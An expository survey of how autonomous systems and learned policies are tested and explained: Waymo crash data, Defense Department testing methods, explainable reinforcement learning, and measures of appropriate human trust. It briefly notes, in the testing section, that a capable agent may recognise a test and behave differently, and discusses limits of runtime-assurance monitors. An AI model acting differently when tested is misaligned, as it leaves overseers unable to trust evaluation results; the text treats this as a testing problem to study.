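Waymo's safety advantage also depends on the type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up about half of the fleet's remaining injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A passenger could not tell from the figure of 82% that much of the remaining danger probably comes from the driver behind.

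The average leaves out some driving conditions. Waymo bases its comparison on surface streets because it has few freeway miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also combines data from successive versions of its software because each version has too few miles to judge alone, but a passenger rides with only one of them. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. According to the newspaper report, federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix. The weakness had not yet caused a crash there, so a crash rate could not have revealed it.

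Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. The warning is fair, but Waymo deserves some credit for publishing the breakdowns and underlying data. Its competitors have to report their crashes to the federal government but not their miles driven, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

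Policies can also earn the same return while behaving very differently. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for each box it moves and loses 50 for each collision. A policy that moves 100 boxes without a collision scores 100, and so does one that moves 200 boxes with two collisions, but the people who work beside the robot would not consider them equally good. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each part of the reward separately and counting violations of each safety constraint. They also suggest looking at the worst case, such as a robot arm's performance on the object it handles least well. Even two driving policies with similar crash rates can have quite different weaknesses, and a user needs to know the weaknesses of the one she is using.

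### When results do not carry over

The $3/r$ rule assumes that future use will resemble the trials. If low sun affects one drive in a hundred, 6,000 drives chosen at random will include only about 60 with low sun. If none of those 60 drives had a failure, that would be just enough to show that the failure rate in low sun is below 5%. Testers could learn the same thing from 60 drives in total if they went out at the right time of day. Random driving is therefore an inefficient way to learn about a rare condition, and it provides no information about a condition that never came up.

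The Patriot missile system had both problems when it was used in Iraq in 2003. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article in a journal for test engineers, reports that the Army had tested it against aircraft with a few flight tests using live interceptors, tens of passes by real aircraft, and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in any test. Even perfectly realistic tests would probably have been too few. If friendly aircraft flew 20,000 sorties, two shootdowns amount to one in 10,000, and 500 representative trials would have had only about a 5% chance of revealing a problem that rare.

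A learned policy can also pass a test for the wrong reason. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever its vision software detects a certain shade of red. It would do well on any test course where the only red objects were stop signs. The guidebook also covers systems that keep learning after deployment, for which test results show only how the system behaved when it was tested. For example, a vehicle that once got stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid all brown surfaces, which would be a serious handicap on a dirt road.

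Testers cannot check every situation. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, argue that tests should instead establish how and when a system fails, both before deployment and throughout its use. They also point out that aviation certification has relied heavily on human pilots to handle problems the tests missed. Without a pilot, testers have to find more of those problems in advance. A capable agent may also recognise a test and behave differently, which would make its results a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

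### The Pentagon's methods

The guidebook only advises test teams, but Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense says good testing should establish when a system performs well, when it performs badly, and when its performance is uncertain. Several of the methods the department recommends give future users information that an average score would not.

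Boundary testing searches for the conditions in which a system starts to fail. Software simulates the system under many conditions, then runs more simulations where a small change in conditions makes a large difference to the outcome. Suppose a drone lands safely in 99% of simulations with a crosswind of 15 knots and in 97% at 20 knots, but in only 40% at 25. Testers would learn little from more simulations at 10 knots, so they would run them between 20 and 25, then fly the real drone in similar winds to check the result. This gives the operator a practical limit, such as not landing in crosswinds above 20 knots. The limit depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and if the simulated gusts are too gentle, the real limit may be 17 knots.

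In failure-path testing, testers deliberately cause a fault and observe what follows. They might feed the system invalid data, cut its network connection or use up its computer's memory, then check whether it displays a clear error message and whether it recovers, carries on with reduced abilities or fails dangerously. Such a test could have been useful before the low-visibility Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating. Testers could gradually obscure the cameras and measure the time between the first warning and the moment the driver must act. An operator can learn from the results what a failure will look like and how long she will have to respond. The Department of Defense acknowledges that mapping every possible failure path in a complex system is difficult, so a good result covers only the faults that testers thought to try.

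A failed test is more useful if the testers know what caused the failure, so the Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording the system's sensor readings, its internal representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decision. If a truck hits a barrier, these records can help testers work out whether a camera was faulty, the software mistook the barrier for a shadow, or the truck detected the barrier and still chose the wrong path. In the 2019 Florida crash, the Tesla detected the parked Tahoe and did not brake, so a better camera alone would probably not have helped. The cause also matters to the next user, because a mechanic can replace a broken camera, but a truck that mistakes barriers for shadows will probably do it again. The department warns that these records may not be enough to make an AI component understandable, and that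 testers may also need methods of explanation.

Other methods limit the damage a policy can do when nobody fully understands it. In runtime assurance, a separate program monitors the system while it operates and can take control. If a drone is about to leave its permitted area, for example, the monitor overrides the policy and flies the drone back by a fixed routine. The monitor is deterministic (it always responds to the same input in the same way), and it can be much simpler than the policy, which makes it easier to check. An operator who can't predict the drone's route can still be fairly confident that it will stay inside the boundary.

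She should not be too confident in the monitor, though. The Department of Defense says that defining the limits of safe operation and checking them in real time is a significant challenge, and the monitor needs its own testing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention similar fallback controllers but think designers should not explicitly rely on them. A monitor that depends on the same cameras as the policy will miss the same pedestrian when the sun is low. There may also be no safe fallback action. A warehouse robot can stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard.

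Task-based certification applies to autonomous systems the armed forces' practice of qualifying people for one task at a time. A supply vehicle might first qualify to drive itself on clear roads, with instructions to pull over and call a remote operator if it meets a construction crew. After passing further tests, it could qualify for construction zones as well. The user gets a list of tasks and conditions instead of a single grade, which helps her decide how much to trust the vehicle for each job. She still has to notice when a road is no longer clear, unless the vehicle can do so reliably. The Department of Defense acknowledges that grading a complex task involves some subjective judgment, so two test teams might certify the same vehicle for different tasks or conditions.

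An assurance case brings all this evidence together. Its developers state a main claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on paved roads in daylight", and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They might use track tests to support a claim that the vehicle detects a person at 60 metres, and failure-path tests to support a claim that it stops if a camera fails. They also have to list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, every track test may have taken place in a desert when the vehicle will be used in a forest. The developers can answer this by testing among trees or by narrowing the main claim to open ground.

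Waymo uses a safety case, a form of assurance case, to decide whether its system is safe enough to operate without a human driver, and later checks that process against the crash figures. This is sensible because a new version has no crash figures until people are already riding in it.

It is hard to judge how much confidence a whole case deserves. If the main claim depends on five independent smaller claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Real claims are rarely independent, and their probabilities are often a matter of judgment. Developers also usually want approval, so they have little incentive to search hard for defeaters, and an independent reviewer may find more. Few operators will read the full argument, but they need to know the conditions in its main claim. If the claim covers only daytime use, a crew that takes the vehicle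 out at night is relying on it for something nobody has shown it can do.

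## How can a learned policy be explained to the person who relies on it?

An operator who knows the conditions in which testers approved a vehicle still has to judge situations the testers did not foresee, and for that she needs some idea of how the vehicle chooses its actions. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017) uses the term "algorithmic assurance" for any programmed part of an agent built expressly to calibrate a user's trust. It contrasts this with "hard" assurances, such as the structured evidence engineers use to certify a system, which often mean little to the system's operators.

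Israelsen and Ahmed want designers to calibrate what users do as well as what they report feeling. They cite a finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust without a matching change in their behaviour. They also point out that a person who delegates a job needs to know whether the machine can do it as she intends. She does not need to know every step of the machine's reasoning, since following it all would take the effort she hoped to save.

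*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition of explainability for agents trained by reinforcement learning and no standard way to evaluate it. The experiments below therefore use different tasks and measures, so their scores cannot be used to rank the methods.

### Critical states

Huang and colleagues reasoned that a user can skip the many states where any action will do and look only at the few where the choice is important. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to the left, but its action matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard.

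They define these critical states in two ways. One uses the action values $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect after each action. A state is critical if the best action's value exceeds the average by more than a threshold $t$:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s) > t$$

Here $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the average value of all the actions available in state $s$. If a state has four actions with values of 10, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 3.5 and the gap is 6.5, so an action chosen at random would probably be much worse than the best one. If another state's actions have values of 10, 9.5, 9.5 and 9, the average is 9.5 and the gap is 0.5. With a threshold of, say, 3, only the first state is critical.

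The other definition uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log_2 \pi(a|s) < t$$

A policy that gives each of four actions a 25% probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one action 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

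Entropy can identify critical states only if the policy varies its actions when the choice is unimportant. Ordinary training may produce a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, even when the alternatives are almost as good, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a training algorithm that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still earning a high return.

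Even so, they found action values more reliable, because a policy can learn tricks that raise its entropy. For example, if a car's software caps steering commands at a limit, the policy can spread its probability over many commands past that limit, all of which turn the wheel equally far.

To find examples for the user, the researchers ran a policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. Many of these were nearly identical, so an algorithm grouped them into ten clusters based on the network's internal features. The user saw the most critical state from each cluster and what the policy did there.

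She compares these ten examples with her own idea of what matters, and can find three kinds of error:

- **A missing state.** She considers it critical to stop at a red light, but no red light appears in the set.
- **A needless state.** The policy treats slowing down as essential when the car ahead is still far away.
- **A wrong action.** The policy recognises that a state is critical but does the wrong thing in it.

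Any of these might lead her to reject the policy. If she uses it anyway, she should let it act in states that don't matter and in critical states like those where she has seen it act correctly. She should take over in critical states that were missing from the set.

This puts a heavy burden on her, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. She has to know the task well and guess from ten examples which other states the policy treats as critical. She also can't tell why none of the examples shows a red light. The policy may not have learned that red lights matter, or its red-light states may have ended up in a cluster represented by a pedestrian.

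### Two experiments with critical states

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of error. They recruited 72 people online and used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They made up the sets of critical states themselves, so that each set contained at most one error. Five groups saw different sets, and a sixth learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

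People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy significantly less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. Missing and needless states had no significant effect on these ratings. People who encountered them tended to take control more often, but the evidence for this was weak ($p = 0.11$). The result for missing states is a problem for the method, because users have to notice them to know when to step in, and a missing picture is harder to notice than a mistake in a picture.

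Almost half of the people who saw a correct set still chose to take control in a critical situation, though they had seen the policy act correctly in a similar one. They tended to take control less than people who knew only the 95% figure. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since these people had seen very few examples and were answering a questionnaire, where stepping in took no effort.

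The second experiment used real learned policies, which steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One policy had more than three times as much training as the other. It crashed once per 700 time steps, while the less-trained policy crashed once per 640. Many of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. Although its crash rate was only about 9% higher, the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

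Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw each policy's critical states, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and the third saw how each policy acted in randomly chosen states. Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly more from the worse policy ($p = 0.001$). They also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but that difference was not significant. A researcher who relied only on the trust ratings could have missed the effect on behaviour.

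Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. Whether this was an improvement depends on how often the policies would have handled those situations successfully, which the comparison between groups does not show. The difference in how people treated the two policies is better evidence of appropriate trust.

Huang and colleagues leave open what a user should do about a policy that performs well but has strange critical states. They suspect that such a policy will fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. If so, a needless critical state is a useful warning even when the policy scores well.

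### Summaries, alternatives and rewards

A user may also want to know why a policy chooses one action over another, or whether it can handle the current task. Other methods address these questions, and they require different things from the user.

| Method | Question it addresses | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Where does the policy treat its choice as important? | Know the task and notice what is missing |
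| Policy summary | How does the agent generally behave? | Watch selected clips and generalise from them |
| Counterfactual outcome | What would have followed from a different action? | Compare two outcomes and infer a preference |
| Reward decomposition | Which rewards favoured this action? | Read charts of expected reward |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the image affected this choice? | Work out why they mattered |
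| Readable rules | When does the agent take each action? | Follow the logic and know how well it fits |
| Self-reported confidence | Will the agent do this task well enough? | Decide whether to believe the report |

A policy summary is a short selection of an agent's behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used algorithm from 2018, runs the agent in simulation, ranks the states it visits by importance, and makes video clips of the top ones. Like the critical-states method, it measures importance by the gap between action values, but it usually compares the best action with the second-best or the worst instead of the average. If the values are 10, 9.5, 1 and 1, the gap is 0.5 using the second-best action and 9 using the worst, so the choice can greatly affect how a state is ranked.

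Summaries made separately for two agents may show different scenes, which makes the agents hard to compare. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, instead looked for states where two agents would choose different actions, and showed what each did next. In their user studies, people performed better with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. Comparing two versions of a car's software this way could show a driver what an update had changed, which she might miss in separate highlights videos.

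Summaries suit tasks that people can watch. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they are not appropriate for agents such as personal assistants, whose inputs are not visual. It also suggests including situations where the agent is indecisive, since these could indicate its limits. A summary showing only confident decisions might lead a user to overestimate the agent. Researchers have also begun to produce written summaries. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared these with HIGHLIGHTS videos by asking people which of three agents each summary described.

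A counterfactual outcome shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built COViz, a tool that shows these outcomes for a car on a simulated highway. At a chosen moment, it forces a copy of the agent to take its second-best action, then lets the policy control the copy for a few more steps. The user sees both cars move apart on the same road. If the real car pulls into the right-hand lane while the copy speeds up, she might infer that the agent prefers being in that lane to driving faster.

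But one changed action is often easy to undo. The copy may swerve back at once, leaving two nearly identical videos. Amitai and colleagues had this problem when they selected states by the gap between action values, so they instead selected states by how much the two final situations differed in value.

Reward decomposition addresses the agent's reasons more directly. Designers split the reward into parts, such as speed and lane position, and train the network to predict each part separately. An action's value is then the sum over the parts:

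$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose staying in the right-hand lane has an expected value of 6 for lane position and 1 for speed, while overtaking has 2 and 3. The totals are 7 and 5, so the agent stays in its lane, and a bar chart of these values shows that lane position decided the choice. However, the bars show what the agent expects, which may be wrong. Designers also have to plan for this method when they build the network.

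Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different preferences for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping right. They asked 115 people which of two rewards an agent prioritized. People who saw both counterfactual outcomes and reward charts answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for reward charts alone, 42% for counterfactual outcomes alone and 31% for a plain summary. A second study, with 49 people, gave similar results for the three methods it compared.

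The combination has a clear advantage, but the other scores look poor because a person who guessed between two rewards would be right half the time. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless describe each method alone as better than random guessing, which makes sense only if people could also give a third answer. The study tested whether people understood the agents' preferences, so it leaves open whether they could judge how well an agent acts on them. For example, a driver who knows that her car favours speed can predict that it will overtake, but not whether it will do so safely.

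In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, even though it helped people most, and one called it "too confusing". Favourable ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. Participants in the study of *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with cause-and-effect diagrams, rated its explanations of individual situations 4.75 for reliability on average. That is encouraging, but people could give the same rating to a misleading diagram.

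Another kind of counterfactual changes the scene instead of the action, to show what would have to look different for the agent to choose another action. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) did this for agents that play Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. It tested people's trust by asking which agent they would choose to play for them, given a particular goal. This is closer to a user's real decision than a rating is, and the researchers could check the answers because they knew which agent was best for each goal.

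### Saliency maps and their weaknesses

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image an agent receives that shows which pixels mattered most to its decision. Saulières describes three ways to make one. Researchers can alter part of the image and see how the network's output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or use a network with a built-in attention mechanism, which weights some parts of the image more heavily than others. Most of the experiments have used Atari video games.

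Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps that show the influence of whole objects, which are easier to interpret than scattered pixels. Their program paints over one object with the background colour and recalculates the value of the agent's action. If moving right is worth 8 with a ghost on the screen and 11 without it, the ghost's influence is −3 because its presence lowers the value of the move. If removing a pellet lowers the value from 8 to 5, the pellet's influence is +3.

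Forty people tried to predict an agent's next move in Ms. Pac-Man. Those who saw object saliency maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The results varied widely between situations. In one, the agent kept going down towards some pellets, which 60% of the map group predicted, while 75% of the screenshot group expected it to turn left for a cherry, as a human player might. In another, the screenshot group did significantly better. Saliency maps may help most when an agent does something a person would not, but a user cannot know in advance when that will be.

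Saliency maps have also helped people notice when an agent relied on the wrong information. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched agents play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent had learned to rely on "hint pixels" that researchers had added to the screen to reveal good moves. Without saliency maps, 67.7% of the students thought this agent mainly used the ball, while the same percentage identified the hint pixels when they had the maps. The agent resembles the vehicle that stops for anything red, because its score would look fine until someone removed the hints.

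But a saliency map does not show why a region matters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined the common claim that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball through a gap in the bricks so that it bounces around behind the wall. One agent's saliency map was bright around the gap, which seemed to support the claim. The researchers then mirrored the bricks, which put the gap on the other side. If the agent had learned to aim at gaps, the bright region should have moved with the gap, but the map showed a different pattern. A person who believed the claim would have expected the agent to exploit a gap anywhere in the wall.

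Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these were proposed explanations rather than just descriptions of where the agent was focusing, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Blurring or masking pixels can also create images that the game would never produce, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it normally plays.

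Some researchers recommend using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affected an agent's choice, to suggest hypotheses. In a video game, a researcher can then move a brick or a ball and check whether the agent responds as the hypothesis predicts. An engineer with a simulator can run this kind of test, but a passenger in a self-driving car cannot. If she sees a pedestrian highlighted on the car's screen, she may assume that the car will stop, although the map shows only that those pixels affected its choice.

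### Translating a policy into rules

Readable rules let a user work out what an agent will do without watching it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules from records of a trained agent's behaviour.

The first step is to choose concepts a person would recognise. For a car at an intersection, these include whether another vehicle is close, whether it is crossing and whether it is in the same lane. A program uses these concepts to describe each recorded state as a list of facts, and pairs the list with the action the agent took. Another program then searches for the shortest set of rules that implies the recorded actions but not the alternatives. One rule for a warehouse robot amounts to "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a shelf that is ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north".

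The rules only approximate the policy, so Veronese and colleagues measure how well they fit. For each action, they calculate an activation rate, which is how often the rules called for the action when the agent took it. If a car slowed down 200 times and the rules called for slowing in 180 of those cases, the rate is 90%. In the intersection task, the rate was high for slowing down and speeding up but lower for holding a steady speed, which the agent did in many different circumstances. A user could therefore rely on the rules more for changes of speed than for steady driving.

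The measure can mislead on its own, because a rule that called for slowing down in every situation would have an activation rate of 100% for that action. The search for rules is meant to exclude such cases, but she should also ask how often the rules call for an action the agent does not take. The rules are also limited to the concepts researchers supplied. If colour is not among them, no rule can show that a vehicle stops for anything red, and the program may instead find a plausible substitute that happens to fit the records.

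Veronese and colleagues did not test their rules on users. They argue that the field depends too much on user studies, whose results vary with the audience, and needs objective measures as well. Such measures can show that rules match a policy, but not that a tired operator can apply them. *ReShap* (2026) tests this more directly by asking people to infer an agent's action from a state in an Atari game and a readable policy.

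Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, asked people about explanations based on rules. Their agent schedules hospital nurses and follows norms that people wrote rather than a learned policy. If a user asks why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, the program makes a new schedule that gives him that shift and reports which norms the new schedule breaks. In this case, another nurse, Yanni, would lose her preferred shift.

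Twelve people judged two such explanations. Nine said each one made sense immediately, but five wanted more information about Howard's case. The survey was tiny, and people were asked whether they understood the explanations, not whether they could predict the next schedule. Still, these explanations have an advantage over rules derived from a neural network, because they cite the norms the agent actually uses.

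### Systems that report their own confidence

With all of these explanations, the user must still work out whether the system can handle her task. A system could instead estimate this itself and show her the result.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to cross a map containing craters and debris. Before each mission, the robot's software simulated the crossing 100 times. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater and 1 for each move. The software compared the scores above zero with those below, weighting each by its size, and turned the result into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The user then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

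The report reflects more than the chance of success because the outcomes are weighted. Suppose a successful trip scores 70 and a failed one −115. If the robot succeeds in 95 simulations out of 100, the gains outweigh the losses by almost 12 to 1. If it succeeds in 60, the gains are slightly smaller than the losses, even though success is more likely than failure.

The 155 participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abort the mission. Their bonus fell by 5 points for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each move they made by hand, so both overtrust and undertrust cost them money. Missions failed significantly less often when the robot gave accurate reports than when it gave none. Participants drove by hand more often when the robot reported low confidence and less often when it reported high confidence. But they also aborted more missions, so some of the reduction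 in failures may have come from giving up on hard missions.

Accurate reports raised participants' stated trust only slightly, and the increase was not significant. The robot's driving had a far larger effect. Participants trusted a competent robot much more than one that chose half its moves at random.

Some participants had robots whose reports were random, and people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, which is the main danger of the method. Critical states or rules give a user something to check against her own knowledge, but a single word such as "good" gives her almost nothing. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a report made before a mission can quickly go out of date. For example, a car's report of high confidence may be accurate when it sets off but not once the sun is in its cameras.

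A robot's simulations are also only as good as its model of the world. If the model assumes clear cameras, all 100 runs may go well and the robot will report high confidence just before it drives into glare. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, therefore propose that a system should assess five things:

- whether the likely outcomes are good enough
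- how good its planning method is for the task
- how well its model matches the world
- whether it has understood what the user wants
- how it has done on past tasks

They have worked out in detail how to compute only the likely outcomes and the quality of the planning. Checking the model itself would matter most in the glare, but they describe that check as among those that pose fundamental difficulties.

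Software agents built on language models can state their confidence in plain words, without running any simulations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that these statements are still often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It calls for studies of whether seeing reliability figures from tests of consistency and predictability would help people judge an agent more accurately. These figures could also help users decide how much to delegate. A user might hand over a task completely if the agent does it consistently and safely, but require human approval for important decisions if its behaviour is hard to predict.

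## How can we measure whether trust is appropriate?

Explanations and confidence reports are meant to bring a person's trust in a system closer to what the system can do. Researchers test this by asking people how much they trust the system, observing how they use it, or comparing their decisions to rely on it with whether it was right. These methods can produce very different results for the same person.

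### Questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) provided the basis for what became the most widely used trust questionnaire, published in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", and people rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the scores of the negative statements and combine all 12 into one number, because Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale.

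Some later analyses treat trust and distrust as separate factors. A radar operator might be confident in a system's tracking but wary of its tendency to misidentify friendly aircraft. A single trust score near the middle would make her look indifferent.

The questionnaire has other weaknesses. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019) that it skews towards positive ratings, so an average of 5 out of 7 is weak evidence that people trust a system. Expert reviewers for a George Mason University database of research scales say that the questionnaire's developers tested single words but may never have tested the statements that make up the final version. Von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues, who ran an experiment on the questionnaire with 1,485 people, say that AI researchers often have to borrow questionnaires from other fields,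 even though nobody has validated those questionnaires for AI.

Words like "deceptive" also attribute intentions to machines, which annoyed operators and led to poor data. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, avoids such language. Its nine statements cover how well a person thinks she understands the system and how well she thinks it performs. The test comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Porter and Fealing (2022), of the same institute, explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that until recently defence researchers could gauge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. Separate scores are useful because an operator who rates a system's performance highly but her own understanding poorly may not know when to doubt the system.

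Neither questionnaire can show by itself whether trust is appropriate, because a score of 5.5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular failure rate. Researchers can partly address this by asking people about a good system and a bad one and checking that the scores differ. They can also ask people to predict how often a system will succeed. If a driver expects her car to handle 95 out of 100 drives into low sun and it actually handles 70, she overtrusts it by 25 percentage points. But even a driver who correctly predicts 70 may not know which 30 drives the car will fail to handle.

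General questions about trust are also hard to answer when a system is good at some tasks and bad at others. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) describes an instrument for test engineers with questions tailored to a particular machine and task, such as judging a suspicious email. In a pilot, tailoring the questions made the results easier to interpret, although some participants seem to have copied and pasted their answers.

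People's self-reports also predict their behaviour only moderately. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Researchers who want to know what people will do should therefore observe their behaviour.

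### Agreement and taking control

The simplest measures of behaviour count how often people accept a system's advice, change their minds after seeing it, or take control. These counts can detect effects that trust ratings miss. For example, people who saw critical states took over more from the worse driving policy but did not report significantly less trust in it.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that eight measured how often people agreed with the AI and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. A person who accepts 90% of a system's advice may be relying on it sensibly or accepting nearly all of its mistakes.

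Sixteen of the studies measured the accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy matters most in the end, but it doesn't show how people reached those decisions. Someone who ignores a mediocre system can be as accurate as someone who follows it blindly.

### Comparing reliance with who was right

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that have since become common. A person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The measures use only the cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's advice and one of the two was right.

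Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with the person first wrong and the AI right in which she switches to the AI's answer:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times she switches to the right answer}}{\text{times she was first wrong and the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with the person first right and the AI wrong in which she holds firm:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times she keeps her right answer}}{\text{times she was first right and the AI was wrong}}$$

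Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment. Suppose an analyst decides whether each of 100 satellite images shows a missile launcher.

| Before she sees the advice | Cases | What she then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
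| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Only the analyst is right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

Her relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. Her final answer matches the AI's in 87 cases: the 60 where they agreed from the start, the 21 where she rightly switched and the 6 where she wrongly switched. She gets 75 answers right with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have got 80, and she would have got 90 if she had always sided with whichever of them was right. An agency that measured only agreement might be pleased with the 87% and not notice this shortfall.

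She gains from the advice, since she would have got only 60 right alone. But she would get even more right by accepting it every time, which is a concern for anyone who employs her to catch the AI's mistakes.

The two measures should be read together. Someone who switched in a random 70% of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of about 0.70 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.30. The two would add up to about 1 at any rate of random switching, so a sum well above 1 suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad. The analyst in the example switches in 70% of the cases where the AI is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Her sum is 1.10, which means she is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

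The same check casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. They asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to 101.5%, which means that people switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (about 28% of cases) as when it was right (about 30%). They may have just been reluctant to change their minds. The group's accuracy fell slightly after seeing the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

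The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected equal numbers of reviews it got right and wrong so that there would be enough mistakes to study. This made the task unusually hard, because a participant who trusted the AI as much as its usual accuracy justified would have scored badly.

Without such a selection, wrong advice is often too rare to measure how people respond to it. The analyst's relative self-reliance is based on only ten cases, and four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. She would need about 1,000 decisions to reduce that uncertainty to roughly ten percentage points either way.

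Researchers can also lose information by combining the two measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Averaging the two measures might have hidden both effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but did not make people better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

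### Three views of the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers classify such decisions in three ways. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which is based only on whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The other two used the dominance view, which concerns whether the AI's influence on a person does good or harm.

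| First answer, advice, final answer | Analyst's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
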